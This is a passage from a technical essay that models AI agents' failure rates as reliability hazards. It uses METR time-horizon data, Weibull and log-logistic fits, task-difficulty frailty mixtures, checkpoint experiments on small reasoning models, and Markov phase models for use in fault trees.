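The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. The model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had almost the same doubling time, 212 and 213 days. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, all horizons double in the same period.

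For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, not 0.32, which Ord considers within the margin of error. This is a weak test in any case. METR read both horizons off its own fitted curve, so the comparison is between two curves, not between a prediction and a direct count of successes. A Weibull lifetime with a ratio of 0.25 would have a shape parameter of

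k = ln(0.32)/ln(0.25) ≈ 0.82,

which is a moderately falling hazard.

Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. Judged by eye, they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential as a starting assumption because it has one parameter and METR's curve has two, but called for a formal statistical test.

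The constant-hazard model already fitted the human data badly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it. The correct prediction is 0.5^8, or 0.4%, so people succeeded over 50 times as often as a constant hazard implies. Part of the difference may come from pooling people of different ability.

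### A hazard that falls with task length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. A k below 1 means that the hazard falls during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A Weibull always fits at least as well as an exponential, which is a special case of it, but Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

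All the models attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the suite's long tasks are easier per minute than its short ones, k would be lower for every model.

Capability made little difference to the shape parameter k. Newer models had a larger scale parameter, which lowers the hazard at all task lengths, but their k was no closer to the human value. Suppose an agent with k = 0.6 and a group of people with k = 0.37 both have a 50% horizon of one hour. On an eight-hour task, the people succeed 22% of the time and the agent 9%. On a one-minute task, the agent succeeds 94% of the time and the people 86%. With a constant hazard (k = 1) and the same horizon, the success rate would be 0.4% on the eight-hour task and 99% on the one-minute task.

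METR's logistic curve can represent a falling hazard too. In terms of the 50% horizon T, it is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T)^b),

where b = β/ln 2. Statisticians call this a log-logistic lifetime. Its hazard is

h(t) = b(t/T)^b / (t(1 + (t/T)^b)),

which falls throughout if b is at most 1, and rises before falling if b is larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons give a b of almost exactly 1, so its hazard is close to 1/(59 + t) per minute. That is 1.7% per minute at the start of a task and half as much after 59 minutes. METR's own curve therefore already had a falling hazard for this model when Ord proposed a constant one.

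Ord describes the fits of Hamilton's Weibull curves and METR's log-logistic curves as similar, with the log-logistic slightly better. The table compares exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The exponential curve passes through the model's 50% horizon, and the other two pass through both of its horizons.

| Human task time | Exponential | Weibull, k = 0.83 | Log-logistic, b = 1.01 |
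|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.8% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6.0% | 10.9% | 19.5% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| 99% horizon | 51 seconds | 21 seconds | 38 seconds |

The curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the information is, and separate at both ends. In Hamilton's fits the gap can be much larger. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. METR does not report them because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

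For a fault tree, this uncertainty matters more than the choice between k = 0.6 and k = 0.9. A component with a 50% failure probability is of little use in a system that people rely on, so an analyst would usually want the part of the curve where failure probabilities are low, which METR cannot measure.

The true curve may also be less smooth than any of these. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve, shared by 26 AI systems, that relates a task's difficulty for AI to the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

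If we read the agents' success curves as survival functions, the hazard is close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes and jumps afterwards. A Weibull distribution cannot reproduce this pattern, because its hazard only rises or only falls. The jump may come from the tasks rather than the agents, because METR's short and long tasks come from different collections, and the kind of task may change at about the task length where the hazard jumps.

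Even if the curve really does fall, the agent may not be getting more reliable as it works. A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same fall even when the hazard is constant within each task.

### Errors that become more frequent from turn to turn

Experiments that follow a model through a single run avoid this problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that matches common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

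If the model got each turn right with the same probability p, and never corrected an error, the number of turns it could complete with probability s would be

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

This is Ord's formula with turns in place of human minutes. An accuracy of 99% per turn gives a 50% horizon of 69 turns, and 99.5% gives 138, so a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

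Sinha and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to have this effect, and a rate that high would also show on the first turn, so the error rate must have risen.

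Some of the rise over the first few turns probably reflects harder sums rather than the age of the run. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a lookup and no real addition. Later totals are larger. After 100 turns, they have a standard deviation of about 570, so the model usually has to add to a three-digit number.

Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy per turn, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell too as the runs went on. They considered whether it fell because the context was getting longer or because the model was reacting to its own earlier mistakes, which they call self-conditioning.

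To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, which they attribute to context length. It fell further as the share of errors increased.

Larger models did better only when the history contained no errors. In that case, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100, so context length and larger totals made little difference to them over that range. When the history contained errors, their accuracy fell, as it did for smaller models.

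### Which of these effects is a rising hazard?

If the first wrong total counts as failure, every surviving run is error-free, so self-conditioning cannot have started. The hazard at turn 100 is then the error rate at that turn after an error-free history. This hazard rose for the smaller models but stayed almost constant for the largest for at least 100 turns.

Self-conditioning matters when a single mistake is not fatal. A coding agent can recover from one wrong edit, but if that edit makes the next one more likely to be wrong, errors may accumulate until the agent cannot recover. As with two pumps that share a load, the hazard depends on what has already gone wrong as well as on the length of the run.

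### Models that reason before answering

Thinking models, which write out reasoning before each answer, did not show self-conditioning. In the Qwen3 thinking models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards models for getting the right result rather than for continuing a text in the most likely way, and the models' earlier reasoning is no longer in the context, so they reason afresh at each turn. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

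Ordinary models that Sinha and colleagues prompted to reason step by step still did worse after a history of errors. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma3 in the early turns, but the extra text filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, and the shorter the window, the longer the model kept going. In reliability terms, deleting the history works like a partial repair because it removes the accumulated errors without changing the component. This is possible here because the model needs only the latest total from the past, but an agent debugging a large program may need to remember what it tried hours ago.

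A second experiment gave models many words at once and looked for the largest number they could add up correctly in a single turn, at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not complete more than six steps. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,900. However, the search finds only the length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, so it cannot show whether the rate is constant. That would require success rates at several lengths.

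The number of steps is also an incomplete measure of time during a task, because accuracy can depend on how the steps are divided into turns. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed and varied the number per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many steps per turn and badly in between.

### Long runs on more realistic tasks

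Adding up numbers is far from what agents do in practice, so Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs, already annotated by another group, from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that the agent repeated its earlier mistakes until it failed in about 20% of the failed runs on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

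These percentages show that the pattern is common among failures, but they are not hazard rates. Calculating the hazard rate at step 50 would require the number of runs still going well at that step, including those that later succeeded. Sinha and colleagues looked only at failures and acknowledge that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

Limits on a run can also make an agent appear to age. METR stops an agent after a fixed number of tokens or a fixed time. If runs that reach the limit count as failures, the hazard rises sharply at that point, even if the agent was making steady progress. METR reduces this risk for its time-horizon estimates by checking whether each model had a large enough token budget. Anyone estimating a hazard per step or per token from agent logs would have to make the same check, or treat runs that reach the limit as unfinished rather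 than failed.

The models in these experiments are also old now. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is about a fifth of the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 half a year later. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models that further training might change.

### Falling per minute and rising per step

METR's data and the running-sum experiment do not contradict each other, because they use different clocks. Suppose an agent's success rate is Weibull in human minutes with shape k, and the number of steps it takes on a task grows as t^a. Replacing t with the number of steps s gives

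S = e^(−c s^(k/a)),

where c is a constant. This is again a Weibull, but its shape is k/a.

With k = 0.6, if a task that takes people ten times as long also takes the agent ten times as many steps, a = 1 and the hazard falls in both human time and agent steps. If it takes only about four times as many steps, a = 0.6 and the hazard per step is constant. If it takes about three times as many, a = 0.5 and the shape per step is 1.2, so the hazard per step rises. All three agents would have identical success rates in METR's data.

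Failure times can also be measured in tokens of context. If every step adds about the same amount of text and nothing is deleted, the context grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the hazard curve has the same shape on both scales. If the agent's software deletes or summarises old text, the context stops growing while the steps continue. A hazard that increases with context length would then rise over the early steps and level off later.

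An analyst could estimate a from the number of steps in each run, ideally including failed runs, since successful runs may be unusually short. This is not possible with the data that Nguyen and Fithian used, which include the agent, task, outcome and human time for every run but not the number of steps.

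## What success data can and cannot show about rising failure rates

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 2 per hour of human task time on half of its tasks, and at a constant rate of 0.2 per hour on the other half. An analyst who cannot tell the two kinds of task apart sees only the average success rate at each task length.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Hazard of the average curve, per hour |
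|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.10 |
| 1 hour | 13.5% | 81.9% | 47.7% | 0.46 |
| 2 hours | 1.8% | 67.0% | 34.4% | 0.25 |
| 4 hours | 0.03% | 44.9% | 22.5% | 0.20 |

The hazard is constant within every task, but the hazard of the average curve falls by more than 80% because nearly all the long tasks the agent succeeds at are easy.

Proschan encountered this problem in failure records for the air conditioners of 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) reports that the pooled times between failures had a significantly falling hazard (p = 0.007), but a test of each aircraft's own record showed no significant trend. Proschan concluded that each aircraft had its own constant failure rate. A later model that allows for such differences gives a slightly rising rate, roughly proportional to t^0.16.

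*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) analyses each disk model separately to avoid the same error. Demographers have the same difficulty explaining why the death rate falls with age during childhood. According to *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), population survival alone cannot show whether each child's risk falls or the children at highest risk die first.

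Statisticians call an unobserved multiplier on the hazard a frailty. For an AI agent, the frailty is the task's difficulty, which all runs of that task share. Ord raised the possibility of a mixture of frailties in a footnote to the constant-hazard paper, but in a later post still took Hamilton's Weibull fits as evidence that hazards decline during a task.

### Three hazard shapes behind one curve

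Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out what the success curve does and does not imply. In the main model, an agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k).

Here Z is the task's frailty, s is a time scale, and k is the Weibull shape within each task. The success curve S(t) is the average of p over all tasks of length t.

METR fits curves of the form S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T)^b), where T is the 50% horizon. If b is at most 1, every such curve is a mixture of constant hazards. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, b was about 1 and T was 59 minutes. Suppose its hazard is constant within each task but varies between tasks, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/59 per minute. Averaging over the hazard rate λ gives

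∫ e^(−λt) × 59e^(−59λ) dλ = 59/(59 + t) = 1/(1 + t/59),

which is METR's curve for this model.

A hazard that rises in proportion to the time spent on the task (k = 2) can produce the same curve, but only if difficulty varies much more across tasks than it would with constant hazards. About 10% of tasks would have a frailty below 0.01 and about 6% would have one above 100, compared with 1% and practically none with constant hazards.

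The curve does set a lower limit on k. On very short tasks, the average failure probability cannot shrink faster than t^k, because each task's own failure probability shrinks as t^k. METR's curve has a failure probability of about (t/T)^b there. If b were larger than k, it would shrink too fast, so k must be at least b. Zhao proves that every k from b upwards is possible:

- If b is below 1, the hazard within tasks may be falling, constant or rising.
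- If b is exactly 1, it may be constant or rising.
- If b is above 1, it must be rising.

An analyst can check this without refitting, because b is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The same limit applies to a fitted Weibull curve. Hamilton's fitted shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 show only that k is at least that large. Zhao simulated constant hazards with very mixed difficulty and obtained a fitted Weibull shape of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard.

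The fitted slope is also uncertain. In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry compared how well several curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull did about as well as METR's curve. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that much of the difference between models' slopes is noise.

Barry also replaced every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. This cut its 50% horizon from 12 to 9 hours and nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. The value of b implied by the two horizons rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9, so those few failures account for much of the apparent decline in this model's hazard.

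### What repeated runs add

With one run per task, an analyst cannot separate the difficulty of the tasks from the shape of the hazard. With several runs of each task, this becomes possible, because a wide spread in difficulty makes runs of the same task agree. If runs are independent once the task is given, two runs both succeed with probability

p² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k).

This equals the probability that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

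P₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) t),

where P₂(t) is the probability that two runs of a task of length t both succeed. On a log₂ time axis, the curve for two runs is therefore the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k.

In the two-group example, k is 1, so the time doubles. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 34.4% of the time, which is also the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task. If all one-hour tasks were equally difficult, two runs would both succeed only 22.8% of the time.

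The next table gives the success rates on tasks at the agent's 50% horizon, using Zhao's example of a success curve with b = 0.8.

| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising, k = 2 | 50% | 43% |

More agreement between runs of the same task means larger differences in difficulty between tasks. Those differences flatten the average success curve, so success on tasks of any one difficulty must fall more steeply with length than the average does.

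Nguyen and Fithian report that when an AI attempted a task several times in METR's data, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. METR's curves predict about 60% if all runs are independent and tasks of the same length are equally difficult. Under the frailty model, a rising hazard goes with more agreement between runs. For tasks at an agent's 50% horizon, with b = 1, the model predicts that all six runs of a task will have the same outcome for 29% of tasks if hazards are constant and for 62% if k = 2.

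*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis by Jonas Moss in February 2026, also found large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes when the full spread of difficulty was included. A statistician working with METR suggested in reply that some of this spread comes from errors in the estimated human times. His or her own statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

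The direction of the hazard can also be tested without assuming a Weibull. Suppose the average hazard per minute, H(t)/t, does not rise during a task. Then H(2t) is at most 2H(t), so a single run of a task twice as long succeeds at least as often as two runs of the original task both succeed:

P₂(t) ≤ S(2t).

If P₂(t) is larger than S(2t), the average hazard must rise somewhere. This test still assumes that runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

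### The prefix assumption

Even a correct estimate of k only describes how failure changes from short tasks to long ones. Reading it as the hazard within a task requires the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be if they made up a short task on their own.

Suppose an agent completes the 24-step version of a task 90% of the time and the 48-step version 50% of the time. At least two explanations fit:

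| | First 24 steps of the long version | Last 24 steps, if the first 24 were right | All 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix assumption holds | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Prefix assumption fails | 71% | 71% | 50% |

In the first case, the agent accumulates 5.6 times as much hazard in the second half as in the first. In the second case, the two halves are equally risky, but the longer version makes the opening steps harder. Both cases give success rates of 90% on the shorter version and 50% on the longer one, so records of only whether the agent finished cannot distinguish them, even with more runs.

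Zhao proves that this problem is general. If the probability of finishing a task never rises with the task's length, a single survival curve can always pass through the probabilities at different lengths. That curve satisfies the prefix assumption and fits the end-of-task outcomes exactly, whatever happened during the runs. The true model and this curve assign the same probability to every possible set of outcomes, so no statistical method can distinguish them.

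In special cases, end-of-task outcomes can refute the assumption that a longer task begins with the same steps, at the same difficulty, as its shorter version. One case is when agents succeed more often on the longer version. Another depends on how often repeated runs of the same task agree. Suppose half of the 24-step tasks always succeed and half always fail, while every 48-step task succeeds half the time. The average success rate is 50% at both lengths, but some tasks that always fail at 24 steps must sometimes succeed at 48, which is impossible under the assumption. If longer tasks only make the early steps harder, however, the outcomes will usually still be compatible with the assumption.

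A checkpoint solves the problem. In the example, the experimenter only needs to record whether the long runs are still correct after 24 steps, which they would be 90% of the time in one case and 71% in the other.

### Four experiments with checkpoints

Zhao ran this test on a task in which every step has a known answer. The model receives a starting digit x₀ and two lists of numbers, a and b, and computes

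x_k = a_k x_(k−1) + b_k

for each step k. If x₀ is 2 and the first entries of the lists are 3 and 1, for example, x₁ is 7. Every result is a digit from 0 to 9. A 24-step task consists of the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, with the same numbers.

Each of the four preregistered experiments ran 100 new instances eight times at each length. Three used Qwen3-8B and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b, both small open models from 2025 that reason before answering. Zhao kept the preregistrations as dated files and did not deposit them with an outside registry.

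In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. The longer version lowered the success rate on those steps for 65 instances, raised it for 17 and left it unchanged for 18. The other experiments gave gaps in the same direction:

| Experiment | Steps compared | Task lengths | Fall in success, percentage points (95% interval) |
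|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pilot | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Qwen3-8B, replication, same settings | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Qwen3-8B, replication, recommended settings | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, search for the cause | First 24 | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| gpt-oss-20b | First 48 | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

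If length made no difference, each instance would be equally likely to do better in either version. The significance test therefore flips the signs of the 100 paired differences at random and counts how often a gap at least as large as the observed one arises. In the pilot, the p-value was below 0.0001.

With Qwen3-8B's recommended settings, the first 18 steps were almost equally reliable in the 24-step and 48-step versions. In steps 19 to 24, however, the failure rate was 1.8% if the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% if it continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer task raised the failure rate in steps 25 to 30, well before the end of the 48-step version.

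### Longer lists or more steps?

A 48-step task differs from a 24-step task in two ways: the lists are longer and the model must compute more values. To separate these, Zhao gave the models lists of full length but asked for only the first half of the values. This required an extra sentence in the prompt, so another version added the sentence to the short task. The total gap then splits into three parts, in percentage points:

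| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sentence added | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Lists twice as long | 11.5 (7.9 to 15.1) | 16.9 (12.8 to 21.0) |
| Twice as many values requested | 1.3 (−3.5 to 5.8) | 11.4 (6.4 to 16.5) |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The last change also removes the extra sentence, so it does not perfectly isolate the effect of the number of requested values. Longer lists explain the whole gap for Qwen3-8B, although an earlier experiment found a small effect of 3.7 points from requesting more values. They explain about half of the gap for gpt-oss-20b.

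The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less text than most studies of long contexts use. They also made the model write 1.42 times as much, so the harm may come from its longer reasoning rather than from the lists themselves.

Of Qwen3-8B's 1,066 first errors, 68% looked like slips to a neighbouring list entry, because they matched the result of using an entry one or two places away. But 38% matched the result of using an entry five or six places away, so many of the matches are probably coincidences, which are common when every answer is a single digit.

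The effect occurs even without a chain of dependent steps. When Zhao wrote out each expression separately, so that no step needed an earlier answer or a list lookup, doubling the number of expressions still lowered success on the first 24 by 3.6 points.

Runs in which gpt-oss-20b gave no readable answer counted as failures, including 69 of the 800 runs at 96 steps. Even if all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the gap would still have been at least 22.8 points, so unreadable answers cannot explain most of it.

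The main limitation is the task: two small models computed digits from lists, which is very different from an agent debugging software with tools. An eight-hour programming task may start with a larger codebase and longer instructions than a one-hour task, which would make its first hour harder, but the experiments do not show whether this happens.

### A rising hazard within one run

The same checkpoints can test for a rising hazard without the prefix assumption. For a given 48-step task, let P(24) and P(48) be the probabilities that a run is still correct after 24 and 48 steps. If the average hazard does not rise during the run, the second half is no riskier than the first, so

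P(48) ≥ P(24)².

The right side is the probability that two runs are both correct after 24 steps. In the pilot, it was 49.5 percentage points higher than the probability that a single run got all 48 steps right. The gap was 52 to 63 points in the other experiments with Qwen3-8B, and 13 points for gpt-oss-20b, where the comparison was between steps 48 and 96. The hazard therefore rose during the run for at least some instances, though not necessarily at every step.

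On this task, the hazard rose within long runs, and lengthening the task also made its opening steps harder. An analyst with only end-of-task outcomes would attribute both effects to the hazard within a run and overestimate how much it rose. In the replication, for Qwen3-8B at the pilot's settings, Zhao estimated k as 5.2 from end-of-task outcomes and 3.6 from checkpoints within the 48-step runs. With the recommended settings, the estimates were 6.3 and 4.9, but the uncertainty interval for their difference included zero.

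Most of the rise disappeared when Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct value of x₂₄. The failure rate for each block of six steps returned to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in the original 24-step task. The new prompt had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, so this result does not show which difference lowered the failure rate.

### Repeated runs in METR's data

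Zhao also applied the two-run method to METR's two public releases of results, which contain 170 and 228 tasks, with 155 in both. The analysis of leading models covers models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

Runs launched together may fail together, for example because a server was down. This would make runs agree for reasons unrelated to the task and would bias the result towards a rising hazard. To reduce this risk, one version of the analysis uses only pairs of runs from batches started at least an hour apart. Converted from 1/k to k, its estimates and 95% intervals are:

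| Model | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.7 (1.3 to 5.1) | – |
| o3 | 2.6 (1.3 to 5.8) | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.7) |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 (1.9 to 8.1) | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 (1.3 to 6.2) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 (1.6 to 33) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.9 (1.04 to 3.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.8 (0.95 to 3.6) |

A dash marks a model that was not in this comparison, in some cases because too few tasks had runs from different batches. The intervals lie entirely above 1 for all five models in the older release and for three of the five in the newer one. Hamilton's fits to METR's data gave shapes below 1 because they did not separate the differences between tasks from the hazard within each task.

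Across several hundred variations of the analysis, including weaker models, no interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. Many of these variations use overlapping data, so their results are not independent. Failing to detect a falling hazard also does not show that the hazard is constant or rising.

Other work on repeated runs also suggests that failure rates rise. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis, in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon for one run. Constant hazards would make it four times shorter. Under the frailty model, the observed ratio implies a k of about 1.6. An anonymous paper under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), estimates the distribution of task difficulty by a different method and, according to Zhao, also finds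 corrected shapes above 1. All of these results use METR's runs, so a flaw in those data could affect them all.

### How firm is the rising hazard?

The result depends on how METR obtained the human times. When only tasks that people completed under timed conditions are included, none of the ten leading models in the newer release has an interval entirely above 1, though three of five in the older release still do. Across all models with enough data in the newer release, the median of 1/k rises from 0.66 with all tasks to 0.78 with only human-timed tasks, where 1 would mean a constant hazard.

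Errors in the recorded human times can make the rise in failure rate look smaller than it is. Random errors around the true times flatten the success curve, so the same drop in success from one run to two looks like a larger shift in time. This makes 1/k too large and k too small. In the note for METR, Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of the true task length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for such errors lowered the median 1/k for leading models in the newer release from 0.52 to 0.43, which strengthens the case for a rising hazard. But this correction is too large if the true times instead vary randomly around the recorded ones.

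The mix of tasks may matter more. Barry considers it the largest source of uncertainty in METR's horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model did well on a few AI research tasks. If short and long tasks come from different sources with different spreads of difficulty, the relation between the one-run and two-run curves can fail in either direction.

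Correlation between runs would have to be quite strong to explain the result. For the leading models, bringing the estimate down to a constant hazard would take an extra correlation of 0.26 to 0.77, depending on the model. Runs from the same batch showed no clear excess correlation, but the test would probably have missed a moderate one, and runs from different batches can still share a fault.

The prefix assumption is the most serious uncertainty, because METR's outcomes cannot show whether it holds. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task but proportional to t^1.2, where t is the task's length, so that a task twice as long has 2.3 times the hazard per minute from the start. The two-run method would then give k = 2.2, the estimate for GPT-5 in the newer release, even though the agent's failure rate never rises during a task.

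Benchmark designers could test the assumption with modest changes, by building tasks of different lengths with matching openings and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. Running the same instance at two lengths gives the most sensitive test. Zhao also tried a simpler comparison, splitting the 100 instances into two halves and using only one length for each half. This detected the effect in all 200 random splits of the replication data and in 76% of the splits in the experiment on the effect's causes.

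## Modelling agent failures that depend on steps and context

A single exponential basic event cannot represent an agent whose failure rate rises with its history. A Markov chain still can if states are added to record the relevant history, as with ageing pumps.

In principle, a complete set of states always exists, but it is far too large to use. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a loop in which software builds a prompt from the current state, the model replies, and the software moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the reply. If the state includes the agent's files and surroundings, this loop is a Markov chain by construction. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, so the full text of the context can be part of a finite state.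 However, with 100,000 possible tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible contents, so in practice an analyst needs a few states that capture most of the differences in risk.

### An agent with two phases

Suppose an agent is in either a clean state or an error-laden one, which it might enter by writing a wrong assumption into its plan. In the clean state, it fails at a rate of 0.001 per step and moves to the error-laden state at a rate of 0.05 per step. In the error-laden state, it fails at a rate of 0.02 per step. These rates are invented.

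The agent is still clean after t steps with probability e^(−0.051t). Adding the probability that it is error-laden but has not failed gives

S(t) = (50e^(−0.02t) − 19e^(−0.051t)) / 31.

| Step | Runs that have not failed | Share of these that are error-laden | Hazard per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 95% | 37% | 0.008 |
| 50 | 55% | 86% | 0.017 |
| 100 | 21% | 97% | 0.019 |

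If the starting failure rate held throughout, 95% of runs would survive to step 50, compared with 55% in the two-phase model. An exponential lifetime with the correct mean of 69 steps would overestimate early failures, giving a 14% chance of failure in the first ten steps instead of the two-phase model's 5%.

The hazard is constant within each state, but the overall hazard rises because a growing share of the surviving agents have accumulated errors. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the overall hazard fall instead.

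This is a two-phase Coxian lifetime. The agent starts in phase 1, and the rows of the rate matrix Q are (−0.051, 0.05) and (0, −0.02). A fault tree can include the agent in the same way as a pump with two phases, and this adds one state.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. If an agent with errors returns to the clean state at a rate of 0.05 per step (another invented rate), survival to step 50 rises to 67%, and the hazard levels off just below 0.01. The lifetime is still phase-type, but its Markov chain now contains a loop.

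### Observing the phases

The phases in a pump's failure model are often only a mathematical device, but an agent's log can record when an error first appeared and whether the agent corrected it. An analyst can then skip expectation–maximization and estimate each transition rate directly, by dividing the number of transitions by the number of steps spent in the state they leave.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each run and settled the final labels. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by about step 7, had passed the point after which the agent never recovered by about step 12, and had shown the first visible sign of trouble by about step 16. The gap between the first two points suggests splitting the error-laden state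 into two phases, one in which the agent can still recover and one in which it cannot.

Converting these medians directly into constant rates gives values that are too high, because the medians leave out the steps in the 610 successful runs. For example, a median of seven steps would give a rate of ln(2)/7, or about 0.10 per step.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some discouraging evidence about the repair rate. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, but no response in any of the 95 runs fully removed the error. The true repair rate is not zero, however, because the sample included only failed runs, and runs with successful repairs were less likely to fail.

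### Context resets as restarts

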